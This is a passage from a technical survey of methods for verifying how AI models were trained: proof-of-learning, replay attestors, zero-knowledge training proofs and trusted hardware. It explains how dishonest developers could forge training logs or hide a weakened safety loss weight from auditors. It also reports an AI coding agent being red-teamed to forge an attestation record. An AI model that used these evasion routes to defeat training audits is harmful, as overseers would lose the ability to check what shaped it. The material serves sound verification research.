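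Zhang and colleagues (2022) published the first counterexample, a way to produce an acceptable log with less computation than training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, agreed with their conclusion but thought the counterexample weak. One of the proposed attacks failed for both teams. Another worked only when the attacker could choose how often to save the weights and so obtain a loose tolerance. In one test, the verifier accepted an error of 10 per cent of the yardstick distance after 100 steps. Requiring more frequent copies of the weights can block this attack.

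All seven designers of proof-of-learning co-wrote the second paper, which broke their scheme more thoroughly than another team's attack had, although they had some reason to play that attack down. Using the same networks and datasets as in 2021, they showed that a verifier with a fixed tolerance accepts logs whose steps no training run produced, even when it recomputes every step. Producing these logs took far less computation than training. The check fails because the error in recomputing an honest step varies over the run and with the hardware, so a single tolerance large enough to accept every honest step also accepts some false ones.

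The checked steps were not representative because the verifier's rule for choosing them was predictable. A cheat who knows the verifier will check the five largest updates in each epoch can make sure those five are valid, and in the tests the verifier never checked the false ones.

The third premise has not been refuted, but it has not been proved either. Fang and colleagues tried to build entirely valid logs from stolen weights by reordering the training data and by inventing new data, and neither method worked. They conclude that proving such forgery impossible would require answers to open questions about how deep networks learn.

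For a repair, they say, verifiers need a better model of the noise in training. They prove that a tightest workable tolerance exists for each step, but nobody knows how to calculate it. As a stopgap they propose a tolerance that scales with the size of the update. If the log shows an update $g$ and the verifier computes $g'$, the check passes when

$$\|g - g'\| < \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

This rule blocked every attack known at the time, but it would do little to catch a false loss weight. Suppose the helpfulness gradient and the safety gradient both have length 1 and are at right angles. With a loss weight of λ = 0.5, the combined gradient has length 1.12, and with λ = 0.05 it has length 1.00. The difference between these two combined gradients has length 0.45, well under the limit, so a verifier using this rule would accept the false log at every step. Setting the limit at a smaller multiple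 of the update size would help, but the noise restricts how small that multiple can be.

Fang and colleagues also want developers to commit to all their data before anyone chooses which steps to check, since a dishonest developer could otherwise invent data to fit those steps. They suggest relying more on cryptography, which proof-of-learning had avoided because it requires too much computation. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues still listed proof-of-learning as an open problem in the field.

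### Removing the tolerance

If the verifier could reproduce each step exactly, it would need no tolerance and could compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by having the trainer and the verifier calculate at higher precision than the model uses, for instance 64 bits per number instead of 32, and round to 32 bits after each intermediate calculation. The differences between GPUs are in the last few digits, so the rounding usually removes them.

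Rounding fails to make the two runs match when a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose results are rounded to whole numbers, and the developer's GPU gives 2.4999 while the verifier's gives 2.5001. The developer gets 2 and the verifier gets 3, and the runs diverge from there. To prevent this, the developer records that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too. But copying every decision would cause other errors. If the developer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, a verifier that got 2.9999 and also rounded down would end up with 2. The developer therefore logs its choice only when a result is far enough from a representable number (here, a whole number) to be near a boundary, which also keeps the log smaller.

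With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical 32-bit results for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step, and would still have some error.

The scheme is called *optimistic* because clients accept a model by default and pay for a check only if they become suspicious. An auditor then repeats the whole run and builds a Merkle tree over its saved copies of the weights, as the developer did. If the roots match, the developer trained as stated. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes within the tree, halving the part that disagrees each round. With 1,024 copies, ten rounds are enough to find two neighbouring copies, the first of which matches and the second of which doesn't.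 A judge needs to recompute only the training between those two copies to see who is wrong. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Such a check can detect a false λ. If the developer used 0.05 and the specification has 0.5, the recomputed hashes will almost certainly differ from the developer's, starting with the first saved copy. The developer could misreport its rounding decisions, but each false entry can move a number only to the next representable value.

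However, the auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the run, which only a few organisations have for the largest models. It also needs the data, the architecture and the random seeds, and it ends up with an exact copy of the model. Using 64-bit arithmetic also requires much more computation from developers that normally train with 16 bits or fewer.

### How many steps to check

An auditor that can recompute steps exactly may still want to check only a sample. Suppose that a share $f$ of the steps in the log deviate from the specification and the verifier checks $k$ steps chosen at random. Each check misses the deviation with probability $1-f$, so the chance that all of them miss it is

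$$(1-f)^k$$

| Steps that deviate | Chance that 1,000 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| Every step | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 10 in a million | 99% |

The first check would catch a developer that used λ = 0.05 throughout. If the developer used the false weight in only one step out of a hundred, 300 checks would detect it 95 per cent of the time, however long the run. But the verifier would need about 300,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting ten altered steps in a million.

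Sampling therefore works well for checking a recipe claim about what happened throughout the run, but badly for checking a completeness claim that nothing else happened. Ten false steps can matter a great deal, because nothing limits the size of a false step and a single one could replace the entire model. Even steps of ordinary size on a few well-chosen examples can change how a model behaves.

The formula holds only if the verifier chooses the steps after the developer has committed to the log, by a method the developer cannot predict. Each step must also start from exactly the state in which the previous one ended, or a developer could change the weights between steps. With exact hashes, the verifier can easily check this for every step without recomputing anything.

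### Looking for traces of the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes an alternative, which is to look for signs of the training data in the weights. A model tends to slightly overfit examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. If a saved copy of the model does no better than usual on the examples the log lists just before it, the log is suspect.

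According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it applies only to supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer, so it would not cover training on rewards. It also depends on temporary overfitting, which may not always occur.

Another weakness, which matters more for completeness, is that a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and still have trained on other data too. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the method for *Training Witnesses* and found that it could not reliably detect added data.

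### Replaying steps while the run is under way

Liu and Sharma go back to recomputation but move it to the developer's own machines. A small program called the *attestor* runs beside the training program and keeps a record that any verifier can check later. For each training step:

1. The attestor records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch of data.
2. The training program carries out the step, and the attestor records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
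3. The attestor derives a random number from what it has recorded so far, and this number decides whether to replay the step. In the tests it replayed about 1 per cent of steps.
4. If the step is selected, the attestor restores the earlier state, runs the step again and compares the results.

The developer must produce a step's result before it can know whether the attestor will replay that step. The replay uses the same chips, so differences between GPU types do not arise.

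The attestor replays steps using an update program that the developer committed to at the start. Common training software already compiles each step into a self-contained program, which Liu and Sharma extract and hash. The attestor also measures the program's size, since a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it. A fixed loss weight would be part of the program, so if the developer committed to a weight of 0.5 and trained with 0.05, the first replay should fail. The chance that 1,000 steps pass without a replay is about 0.004 per cent.

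The records form a *hash chain*. Each record contains the previous record's hash and a signature made with a key that the attestor uses once and then replaces. Changing an old record changes its hash, which breaks the link to the next record, and the key needed to sign the altered record no longer exists.

The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a *sketch*, must be quick enough to compute at every step. The attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix, which gives $l$ weighted sums of each row, and then hashes the result. With three weights in a row and a single sum, changing one weight changes the sum, so a cheat must change at least two to keep it the same. In general, a hidden change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in any row it affects. This almost certainly holds because the fixed matrix is generated from random numbers.

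The attestor also compares one randomly chosen weight at each replay to catch changes that the sketch misses. Such changes have to be spread over many weights, so this comparison is more likely to detect them.

The optimiser's state has a separate hash. The attestor also records an ordinary hash of the data batch and a hash of every short run of consecutive words or word pieces in it. A verifier who has a passage, such as a test question, can use these hashes to check whether it appeared in training.

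### What the soundness theorem guarantees and what the tests found

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest developer always passes. They also prove a limit on how often a dishonest one can. Let $p$ be the probability of a replay, $N$ the number of weights in the model, and $g$ the smallest number of weights that a hidden change can touch. If at least $m$ steps are false, the verifier accepts with probability at most

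$$\left(1 - \frac{p\,g}{N}\right)^m$$

apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the underlying cryptography.

This guarantee is weak for large models. With 2 billion weights, a 1 per cent replay rate and, for illustration, $g = 100$, the guaranteed chance of catching a false step is one in 2 billion. Even if a million steps were false, the theorem would guarantee only a 0.05 per cent chance of detection.

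The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the developer keeps every false update from showing up in the sketch. If the false updates do show up, replaying any one of those steps exposes the change, and the chance of escaping detection falls to $(1-p)^m$, as in the sampling formula. With $p = 0.01$, a developer who falsifies 500 steps escapes detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who falsifies only a handful will usually still escape.

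The method's practical strength depends on how hard the sketch is to fool, and the evidence on this is experimental. Liu and Sharma swapped, added and removed training data, and at a 1 per cent replay rate they detected nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective. The detection rates closely matched their predictions. They also tried to change the answers of a model with 100 million weights on chosen texts without changing its sketch, but every altered model they report failed the check. In another test, the check missed some changes, but these had almost no effect on the model's output. These results are encouraging, though someone else might find a better attack, and a larger model may offer more room for one.

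The method adds modest overhead to training. With a model of 2.02 billion weights, Liu and Sharma found that training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They ran the test on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs over 100 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), far fewer than a model of this size normally trains on. The method slows training least when the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, because the attestor can do its copying while they wait. That is promising for bigger runs, but nobody has reported a test on thousands of chips. The verifier needs no GPU and reads the record from start to end on a single processor core.

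### Whom the verifier trusts and what it sees

All of this relies on the attestor, which runs on a machine the developer controls. To protect it, Liu and Sharma scramble its code so that the developer cannot easily read the keys inside or change what the code does. They assume the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the attestor. Someone who extracted its long-term signing key could presumably sign a record of a run that never took place.

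Liu and Sharma tested the software by giving it to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and telling the agent to produce a valid record for a model that had trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but a company with a valuable model to protect could work on the same task for months. The software had no professional security audit, and Liu and Sharma do not claim that the scrambling is completely secure. Their design also allows a zero-knowledge proof to replace the scrambled program, but the reported overheads are for the scrambled program.

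The verifier also needs the initial weights and optimiser state. If these come from a previously trained model, Liu and Sharma assume that the developer has not hidden much in it that an inspection would miss.

They built the system mainly for research papers, whose authors often publish their models anyway, and consider three levels of openness:

| Setting | What the verifier gets | What it can check |
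|---|---|---|
| Open training | Training and test data, training procedure and settings, architecture, weights | Which data the run used, and that the test data was not part of it |
| Open weights | Test data, architecture, weights | That the test data was not part of the training data |
| Access to answers only | The model's answers | Nothing |

The method therefore does not meet the condition that the weights stay hidden, since the verifier needs the finished weights to compute their sketch and look it up in the record. A developer can hide the training procedure, including the loss, but then, as with any hidden specification, the verifier cannot tell whether the update program contains a safety term.

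A developer might avoid the first problem by proving in zero knowledge that its hidden weights have the recorded sketch. The proof would cover only one multiplication per weight matrix and some hashing, a tiny fraction of the work in a training run. If the initial weights came from a public random seed, they would reveal nothing worth protecting. Liu and Sharma have not built such a proof, and even with one, the verifier would still have to trust the attestor.

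## Proving a run in zero knowledge

Liu and Sharma's method requires the verifier to trust a program on the developer's own machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes that need, because a developer that did not carry out the stated calculation cannot feasibly produce a valid proof, but the developer has to do far more computation than training alone requires. So far, researchers have proved training steps for small networks and small adjustments to large ones. A design from June 2026 is intended for much larger runs and would prove only a sample of the work.

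### Turning a training step into equations

A proof system checks equations, called *constraints*, between numbers, some of which the developer keeps hidden. To prove a training step, the developer writes it as a list of constraints that all hold only if the step was done correctly.

The numbers come from a *finite field*, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with arithmetic that wraps around at $p$. If $p$ were 101, then 100 + 3 would equal 2, and 100 would act as −1. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about $2^{254}$ elements, so training values are far too small in magnitude to wrap around.

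Weights are rarely whole numbers, so these systems use fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 100, the developer stores 0.37 as 37 and 0.5 as 50. Their product, 1,850, has a scale of 10,000, so the developer has to divide by 100 and drop the remainder to return to the original scale. A field has no such operation, so the developer supplies the quotient 18 and the remainder 50, and the constraints check that 1,850 = 100 × 18 + 50 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

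A very small model shows where the loss weight enters the computation. The model has two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights 2 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and applies *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to get the output $a$. The helpfulness loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-5)^2$, which is lowest when the output is 5, and the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, which is lowest at 0. The objective is the helpfulness loss plus the safety loss multiplied by a loss weight of 0.5. A step size of 1 keeps the numbers whole. In the table, an "error" is the rate at which a loss rises as the output rises.

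| Part of the step | Constraint | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ | 4 = 2×1 + 1×2 |
| ReLU | $a = \max(z, 0)$ | 4 = max(4, 0) |
| Helpfulness error | $e_{\text{help}} = a - 5$ | −1 = 4 − 5 |
| Safety error | $e_{\text{safe}} = a$ | 4 = 4 |
| Combined error | $e = e_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, e_{\text{safe}}$ | 1 = −1 + 0.5×4 |
| Back through ReLU | $d = e$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 = 1 |
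| Gradients | $g_1 = d\,x_1,\; g_2 = d\,x_2$ | 1 = 1×1, 2 = 1×2 |
| Update | $w_1' = w_1 - g_1,\; w_2' = w_2 - g_2$ | 1 = 2 − 1, −1 = 1 − 2 |

λ appears only in the combined error row of the table. If the developer secretly used λ = 0.05 instead of 0.5, the combined error would be −0.8, the gradients −0.8 and −1.6, and the new weights 2.8 and 2.6. These values satisfy every other row but fail the combined error row, where the right-hand side is 1 with λ = 0.5. A single failure prevents a valid proof, provided the proof covers every constraint.

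The table also shows why a second loss term can add little work. The safety loss added two rows, the safety error and the combined error, but only one multiplication. The program adds the two errors before it starts the backward pass, so computing the gradients takes no extra work. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a training step takes about three million multiplications per example, one million in the forward pass and two million in the backward pass. A second loss on the same outputs adds about a thousand multiplications. If λ is hidden, each of these multiplies two hidden numbers, which takes slightly more work to prove than multiplying by a public constant.

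The reduction in proving work depends on reusing the forward pass. If the safety loss applies to separate examples, each needs its own forward and backward pass, so the amount of work depends on how many examples are in the batch. If the loss uses another model, such as a reward model, the developer must also prove that model's calculation.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a large model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a separate constraint for every multiplication would make the proof enormous. The *sumcheck protocol* instead lets the verifier check a long sum of products by sending the prover a few random challenges.

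Take the weighted sum from the table, 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. The developer draws a straight line through the two weights, with the value 2 at $X=0$ and 1 at $X=1$. That line is $W(X) = 2 - X$. The line through the inputs is $I(X) = 1 + X$. The developer sends the verifier their product:

$$g(X) = (2 - X)(1 + X) = 2 + X - X^2$$

The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 2 = 4$, as claimed. To check that $g$ is the product of the two lines, it then picks a random number, say 7. The lines give $W(7) = -5$ and $I(7) = 8$, whose product is −40, which matches $g(7) = 2 + 7 - 49 = -40$.

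If the developer had claimed a sum of 5, it would have had to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a check at a point chosen at random from $2^{254}$ numbers would almost certainly expose the false claim.

Each round of questions halves the length of the sum, so a sum of 16,384 products takes 14 rounds. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier combines all the entries into one number using random multipliers, then runs a sumcheck on that number. The verifier's work therefore grows much more slowly than the matrices.

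At the end, the verifier needs the value of $W(7)$ but must not see the weights. The developer has already committed to the line through the weights using a *polynomial commitment*, which lets it prove the value at one point without revealing the rest. Liao and colleagues note that the plain sumcheck protocol would still leak some of these values, so zero-knowledge versions hide them too. The developer can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far. The choices stay unpredictable because the developer cannot predict a hash before fixing its input. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

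### Handling functions that are not sums and products

ReLU involves a comparison, which sums and products do not express directly. One solution is a *lookup table*, a public list of every allowed pair of input and output. The developer proves that each hidden pair is somewhere on the list. To do this, it turns each pair into a single number. Call the hidden numbers $s_i$ and the numbers in the table $t_j$, and let $m_j$ be how often the developer used each table entry. The verifier picks a random $\beta$, and the developer proves that

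$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

If a hidden pair is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every $\beta$.

Language models also use exponentials, for example to turn scores into probabilities. These have too many possible inputs for one table, so Liao and colleagues split each input into digits. For instance, $e^{-3.47}$ equals $e^{-3} \times e^{-0.4} \times e^{-0.07}$, so three tables of ten entries can replace one of a thousand. Their system uses five digits and tables of 65,536 entries.

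*zkDL* handles ReLU by splitting each number into a magnitude and a sign. The same sign determines whether the value passes forwards and whether the gradient passes backwards, so the developer cannot use a different sign for each.

Optimisers add more constraints. Running averages need only sums and products, plus a commitment to carry the averages from one step to the next. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, also divides by square roots. Checking a root is easier than calculating one. To prove that 14 is the square root of 200, rounded down, the developer shows that $14^2 \le 200 < 15^2$.

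### Joining the steps

*Recursion* lets a developer prove a whole training run with a single proof. Without it, the developer could prove each step separately and check that each one starts from the weights where the last one ended, but the verifier would receive 100,000 proofs for a run of 100,000 steps. To use recursion, the developer writes the verifier's checking procedure as constraints, then proves for step 2 both that the step is correct and that the developer has a valid proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 covers the proof for step 2, and so on, until the final proof covers the whole run.

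Checking a proof inside another proof takes a lot of time and memory, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed Kaizen to reduce both. They report that it is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion and uses a 27th of the extra memory. The final proof takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of how many training steps it covers.

In *zkDL*, once the developer has committed to the signs and magnitudes, it doesn't have to prove the layers in the order it computed them. It can stack similar matrix products from many layers and steps and prove them together. The commitments then grow only with the square root of the number of stacked products.

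Both techniques reduce the verifier's work, but the developer still has to prove every training step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the developer's work is therefore proportional to the number of steps, so they looked for a way to certify the result instead.

### What the working systems prove and what they cost

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved a training run for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input, on a 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 inputs each. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) proved the training of a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Their system combines sumcheck, lookup tables and recursion. Liao and colleagues, whose paper was later published at a security conference as VeriLoRA, proved *LoRA*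 fine-tuning of much larger language models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to some of the layers.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | A whole run | About 1 hour, plus up to 10 minutes once the model is known | Under 350 MB | Under about half a minute, plus a few seconds |
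| *zkDL* | 8-layer image network, 10 million weights | Updates on batches of 64 | Under 1 second per step | Grows more slowly than the number of steps | Grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | VGG-11 image network, 10 million weights | All steps so far, in batches of 16 | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Li and Fan (SUMMER) | Recurrent text network, 12 million weights | All steps so far | 70.1 seconds per step | 165 kB | 0.02 seconds |
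| Liao and colleagues (VeriLoRA) | OPT-13B language model, 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | One LoRA step on one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments, plus the proof | 3.73 seconds |

These figures are not directly comparable. *zkDL* appears to need about 1/64 of a second per image, while Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needs 56 seconds, about 3,600 times as long for a network with the same number of weights. But Kaizen's time includes the recursion that keeps its proof small. Its network, VGG-11, is also convolutional, which means it applies each weight at many places in an image and does many more multiplications per weight than a simpler network.

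The 13 billion in the last row is the size of the full model. LoRA trains only a tiny fraction of those parameters, so the developer doesn't have to prove weight gradients for the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a proving time of about 250 seconds for this system, which matches the original measurement but excludes the time for commitments. If the two times are additive, the total is more than 13 minutes. The measurement also covers only one step on a single example, while ordinary fine-tuning uses larger batches and many steps.

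None of these systems is close to proving a frontier training run. At 70.1 seconds per step, proving 100,000 steps of Li and Fan's 12-million-weight network would take about 81 days, and a model such as Llama 3.1 405B has about 34,000 times as many weights. Several machines might share the work, but this would not reduce the total computation.

### Proving the arithmetic that GPUs actually use

The systems in the table prove fixed-point calculations, but the GPUs that train large models use floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that moves the point, so it can represent very small and very large values. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest positive number is about 0.000015, so an update of 0.000001, which a floating-point program could keep, rounds to zero.

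A developer could carry out the whole run in fixed-point arithmetic and deploy the result, so that the proof applies to the deployed model, but it would give up the floating-point arithmetic its chips were built for. If it instead trains in floating point and proves a fixed-point copy of the run, small differences can grow over thousands of steps, as Jia and colleagues found when they repeated runs on GPUs.

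Sumcheck cannot be used directly with floating-point numbers because it relies on rearranging sums without changing the result, and with rounding, the result can depend on the order of addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain the problem with an older test for matrix products. To check that $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. In exact arithmetic, the two are equal if $C$ is correct. In floating-point arithmetic, the two calculations add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the test would reject an honestly computed $C$.

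*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano et al., 2025) addresses this by allowing a bounded error, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They think this approach could cut the computation needed to prove floating-point matrix products by a factor of ten to a hundred. It still needs commitments that stay secure when values match only approximately, and an error limit that separates rounding from cheating. Proof-of-learning had the same difficulty setting its tolerance.

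Another option is to write the rounding rules as constraints. The developer splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and the constraints check how the GPU multiplied, aligned, added and rounded them. The proof then covers exactly what the chip did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for every multiplication and addition, though it could take between 50 and 150. A single matrix product in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, on a text of 2,048 tokens, would need about 50 trillion constraints. At the speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would take 14 hours to prove it.

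### A design that proves only a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose to check only some of the numbers in some of the steps. Their design, published as a preprint in June 2026, would work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer commits to its hidden training specification, its dataset and its initial weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. During each step, the developer's GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of intermediate results in every layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes these roots in a hash chain.
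3. Devices on the cables between the developer's machines, called *network taps*, hash the data passing through.
4. After the run, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
5. The developer repeats each selected step from stored weights and proves that the selected entries follow from the specification and match the published roots. If a value travelled between machines, the proof also has to match it to the tap's record.

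The taps are needed because the developer produces all the other commitments itself. Without the taps, it could publish a consistent set of roots for a run that never happened while its machines did something else. The stronger version uses a passive device that the auditor owns. A weaker version uses programmable network cards that sign their own records. These cards are easier to install but require trust in the manufacturer.

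The auditor picks 4,605 entries at random from each matrix product it checks. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$. The chance rises to 1 per cent if one entry in a thousand is wrong, and to 63 per cent if one in ten thousand is wrong.

A false loss weight would change many entries, but possibly only one calculation would be incorrect. In the small example above, every row except the combined error was consistent with λ = 0.05. The same could happen in a model with 126 layers, where all the later calculations would follow correctly from the false error. Always checking the loss would not solve this, because the developer could compute the combined error correctly and swap in a false one later in the backward pass. The auditor needs to check either a whole step or enough randomly chosen places.

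The published specification format also has no separate entry for the loss. Adding a field for loss terms and their weights should be simple, since the design includes the arithmetic needed for a standard language-model loss. Any claim about λ depends on that field.

### Limits enforced while the run goes on

To enforce a limit that the developer announced before training, each step proof carries a running total, and a constraint keeps the total below the limit. For computation, this is

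$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

where $F_{\text{step}}$ is the number of operations in one step according to the specification. If each step uses $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations and the limit is $10^{25}$, the developer can produce valid proofs for 25,000 steps and no more. The counter adds fewer than 100 constraints to each step proof, which is negligible.

Other limits need different evidence. To show that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of the dataset, the developer would run the classifier inside the proof on a random sample of documents. By a standard statistical bound, measuring the share to within one percentage point with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 35,000 documents. If the specification lists the value of λ for every step, the program could verify a minimum for λ by checking the list once. If the training program adjusted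 λ during the run, verifying the minimum would require a counter.

A counter adds up only what the developer declares, so the auditor must also look for undeclared computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways to hide it. A wider model would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, which a single check of the committed weights would reveal. A deeper model would produce the wrong gradients and more network traffic than expected. Extra steps would cause extra network exchanges. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use examples outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would find one with over 99 per cent probability. If it trained on a tenth more data than declared, the auditor would need 49 checks to reach the same probability.

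These methods work well for finding large amounts of hidden training, which is what matters for a computation threshold. They are less useful for showing that nothing else shaped the model. A short extra fine-tuning run that fits on one machine sends nothing over the cables between machines, so the taps would not detect it. The verifier would still need to check that the deployed model matches the final commitment.

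### From 500,000 times the cost to a few per cent

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues (2025), that the existing approach to zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the new design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs, but this figure is not directly comparable because the design leaves most of the run unproved.

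Most of the 2 to 10 per cent overhead comes from making GPUs give exactly repeatable results, the only part that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. When they trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, repeatability made each step 1.6 per cent slower with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent slower with texts of 8,192. They estimate that computing the Merkle roots adds another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Storage costs little if the developer keeps only the last 100 copies of the weights, which would take 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Auditing the whole run after it ends requires the developer to keep every copy or be able to recreate each one exactly.

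The proofs cost extra. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of a 100,000-step run with a budget of $100 million. The auditor requests 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer in one direction, 100 checks of six layers, and 10 checks of entire steps. These checks cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33 per cent of the budget.

Checking an entire step, even with sampled entries, takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000, which is 14 times the roughly $1,000 cost of training the step in this example. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion. The seven-hour figure assumes 2,048 tokens per step. Large runs use millions, and each weight's gradient is a sum over all of them, so the proof would take longer unless the auditor also sampled parts of the batch.

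Ten full-step checks would catch a developer that used the wrong λ throughout. If it used the wrong λ in only 1 per cent of steps, they would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and the cheaper checks would help only a little. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their main security estimate on 1,000 sampled steps, which reduces the chance of missing such a developer to 0.004 per cent. They estimate that 500 to 1,000 such checks would cost $7 million to $14 million. They expect that enforcing a computation limit could cost only $15,000 to $25,000, but that detailed claims about the training procedure would need closer to 500 checks. A claim about λ is one of these detailed claims, so proving it could cost about as much as all the other overhead combined. Even then, if only one of 100,000 steps is false, an auditor that checks 1,000 of them has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

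### What still has to be built

Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable first version would take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge. *zkDL* and Abbaszadeh and colleagues both proved training steps, including the backward pass, for networks with 10 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in one place that nobody has done this for a model with a million or more weights, which is wrong if taken literally. Elsewhere they claim only that nobody has done it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The earlier systems do not contradict this, since they use fixed-point numbers and prove either the training of smaller networks or LoRA fine-tuning. If the floating-point version turns out to have a fundamental obstacle, the design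 will need to change.

Making GPUs repeatable may also slow training more than the measurements suggest. Large runs often split each layer's calculations across the GPUs in a machine, which then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the standard software did not give repeatable sums for arrays above 128 megabytes. The settings that made the sums repeatable reduced the speed of this communication by 64 to 89 per cent. They expect custom software could avoid most of this slowdown.

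Hardware faults could also cause an honest developer to fail a check. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B might contain between 100 and 1,000 such events. A dishonest developer could blame a false step on one of these faults. Telling faults from deliberate false steps would require better data on how faults occur.

The design covers only *dense* pre-training, in which every weight is used to process every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, the network sends each token to a few of its many parts, so the developer would also have to commit to those choices and prove them. The specification would also have to include the load-balancing terms often used with such models. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, in which the model trains on its own outputs. The developer would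 have to prove how the model generated those outputs as well as how it trained on them.

The network taps also miss all traffic between GPUs in the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the GPUs could hash this traffic themselves inside a TEE, but current GPUs lack the necessary interface and speed.

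## Attesting a run with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a developer replace most of the proving work with a signature. The training program runs in a part of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and the processor signs a statement of which program it loaded. Training keeps most of its speed, and the verifier only has to check signatures and hashes. But the verifier also has to trust several properties of the hardware that are not mathematically guaranteed.

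### How a processor vouches for a program

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that no software can read, so that person sees only scrambled data. Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can move existing software into them with few changes.

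*Remote attestation* lets an outsider check what such a machine is running without going near it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes its parts, which fit together like this:

1. The maker fuses a unique secret key into each chip. The chip uses it to certify a second key for signing reports, and the maker's own certificates vouch for the chip.
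2. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, the *measurement*.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing the measurement, the firmware version and that number, signed with the second key.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from that key up to the maker's public root certificate, checks the signature, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

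In step 2, the processor updates the measurement $m$ with each new piece of software:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next piece}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing any piece or the order of the pieces changes the final value. The random number in step 3 stops a developer from sending an old report. Without the certificates in step 4, the verifier would know only that somebody's key had signed the measurement.

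NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their own keys and produce their own reports. In confidential mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other, and the verifier checks the reports from both.

### From a signed launch to a training claim

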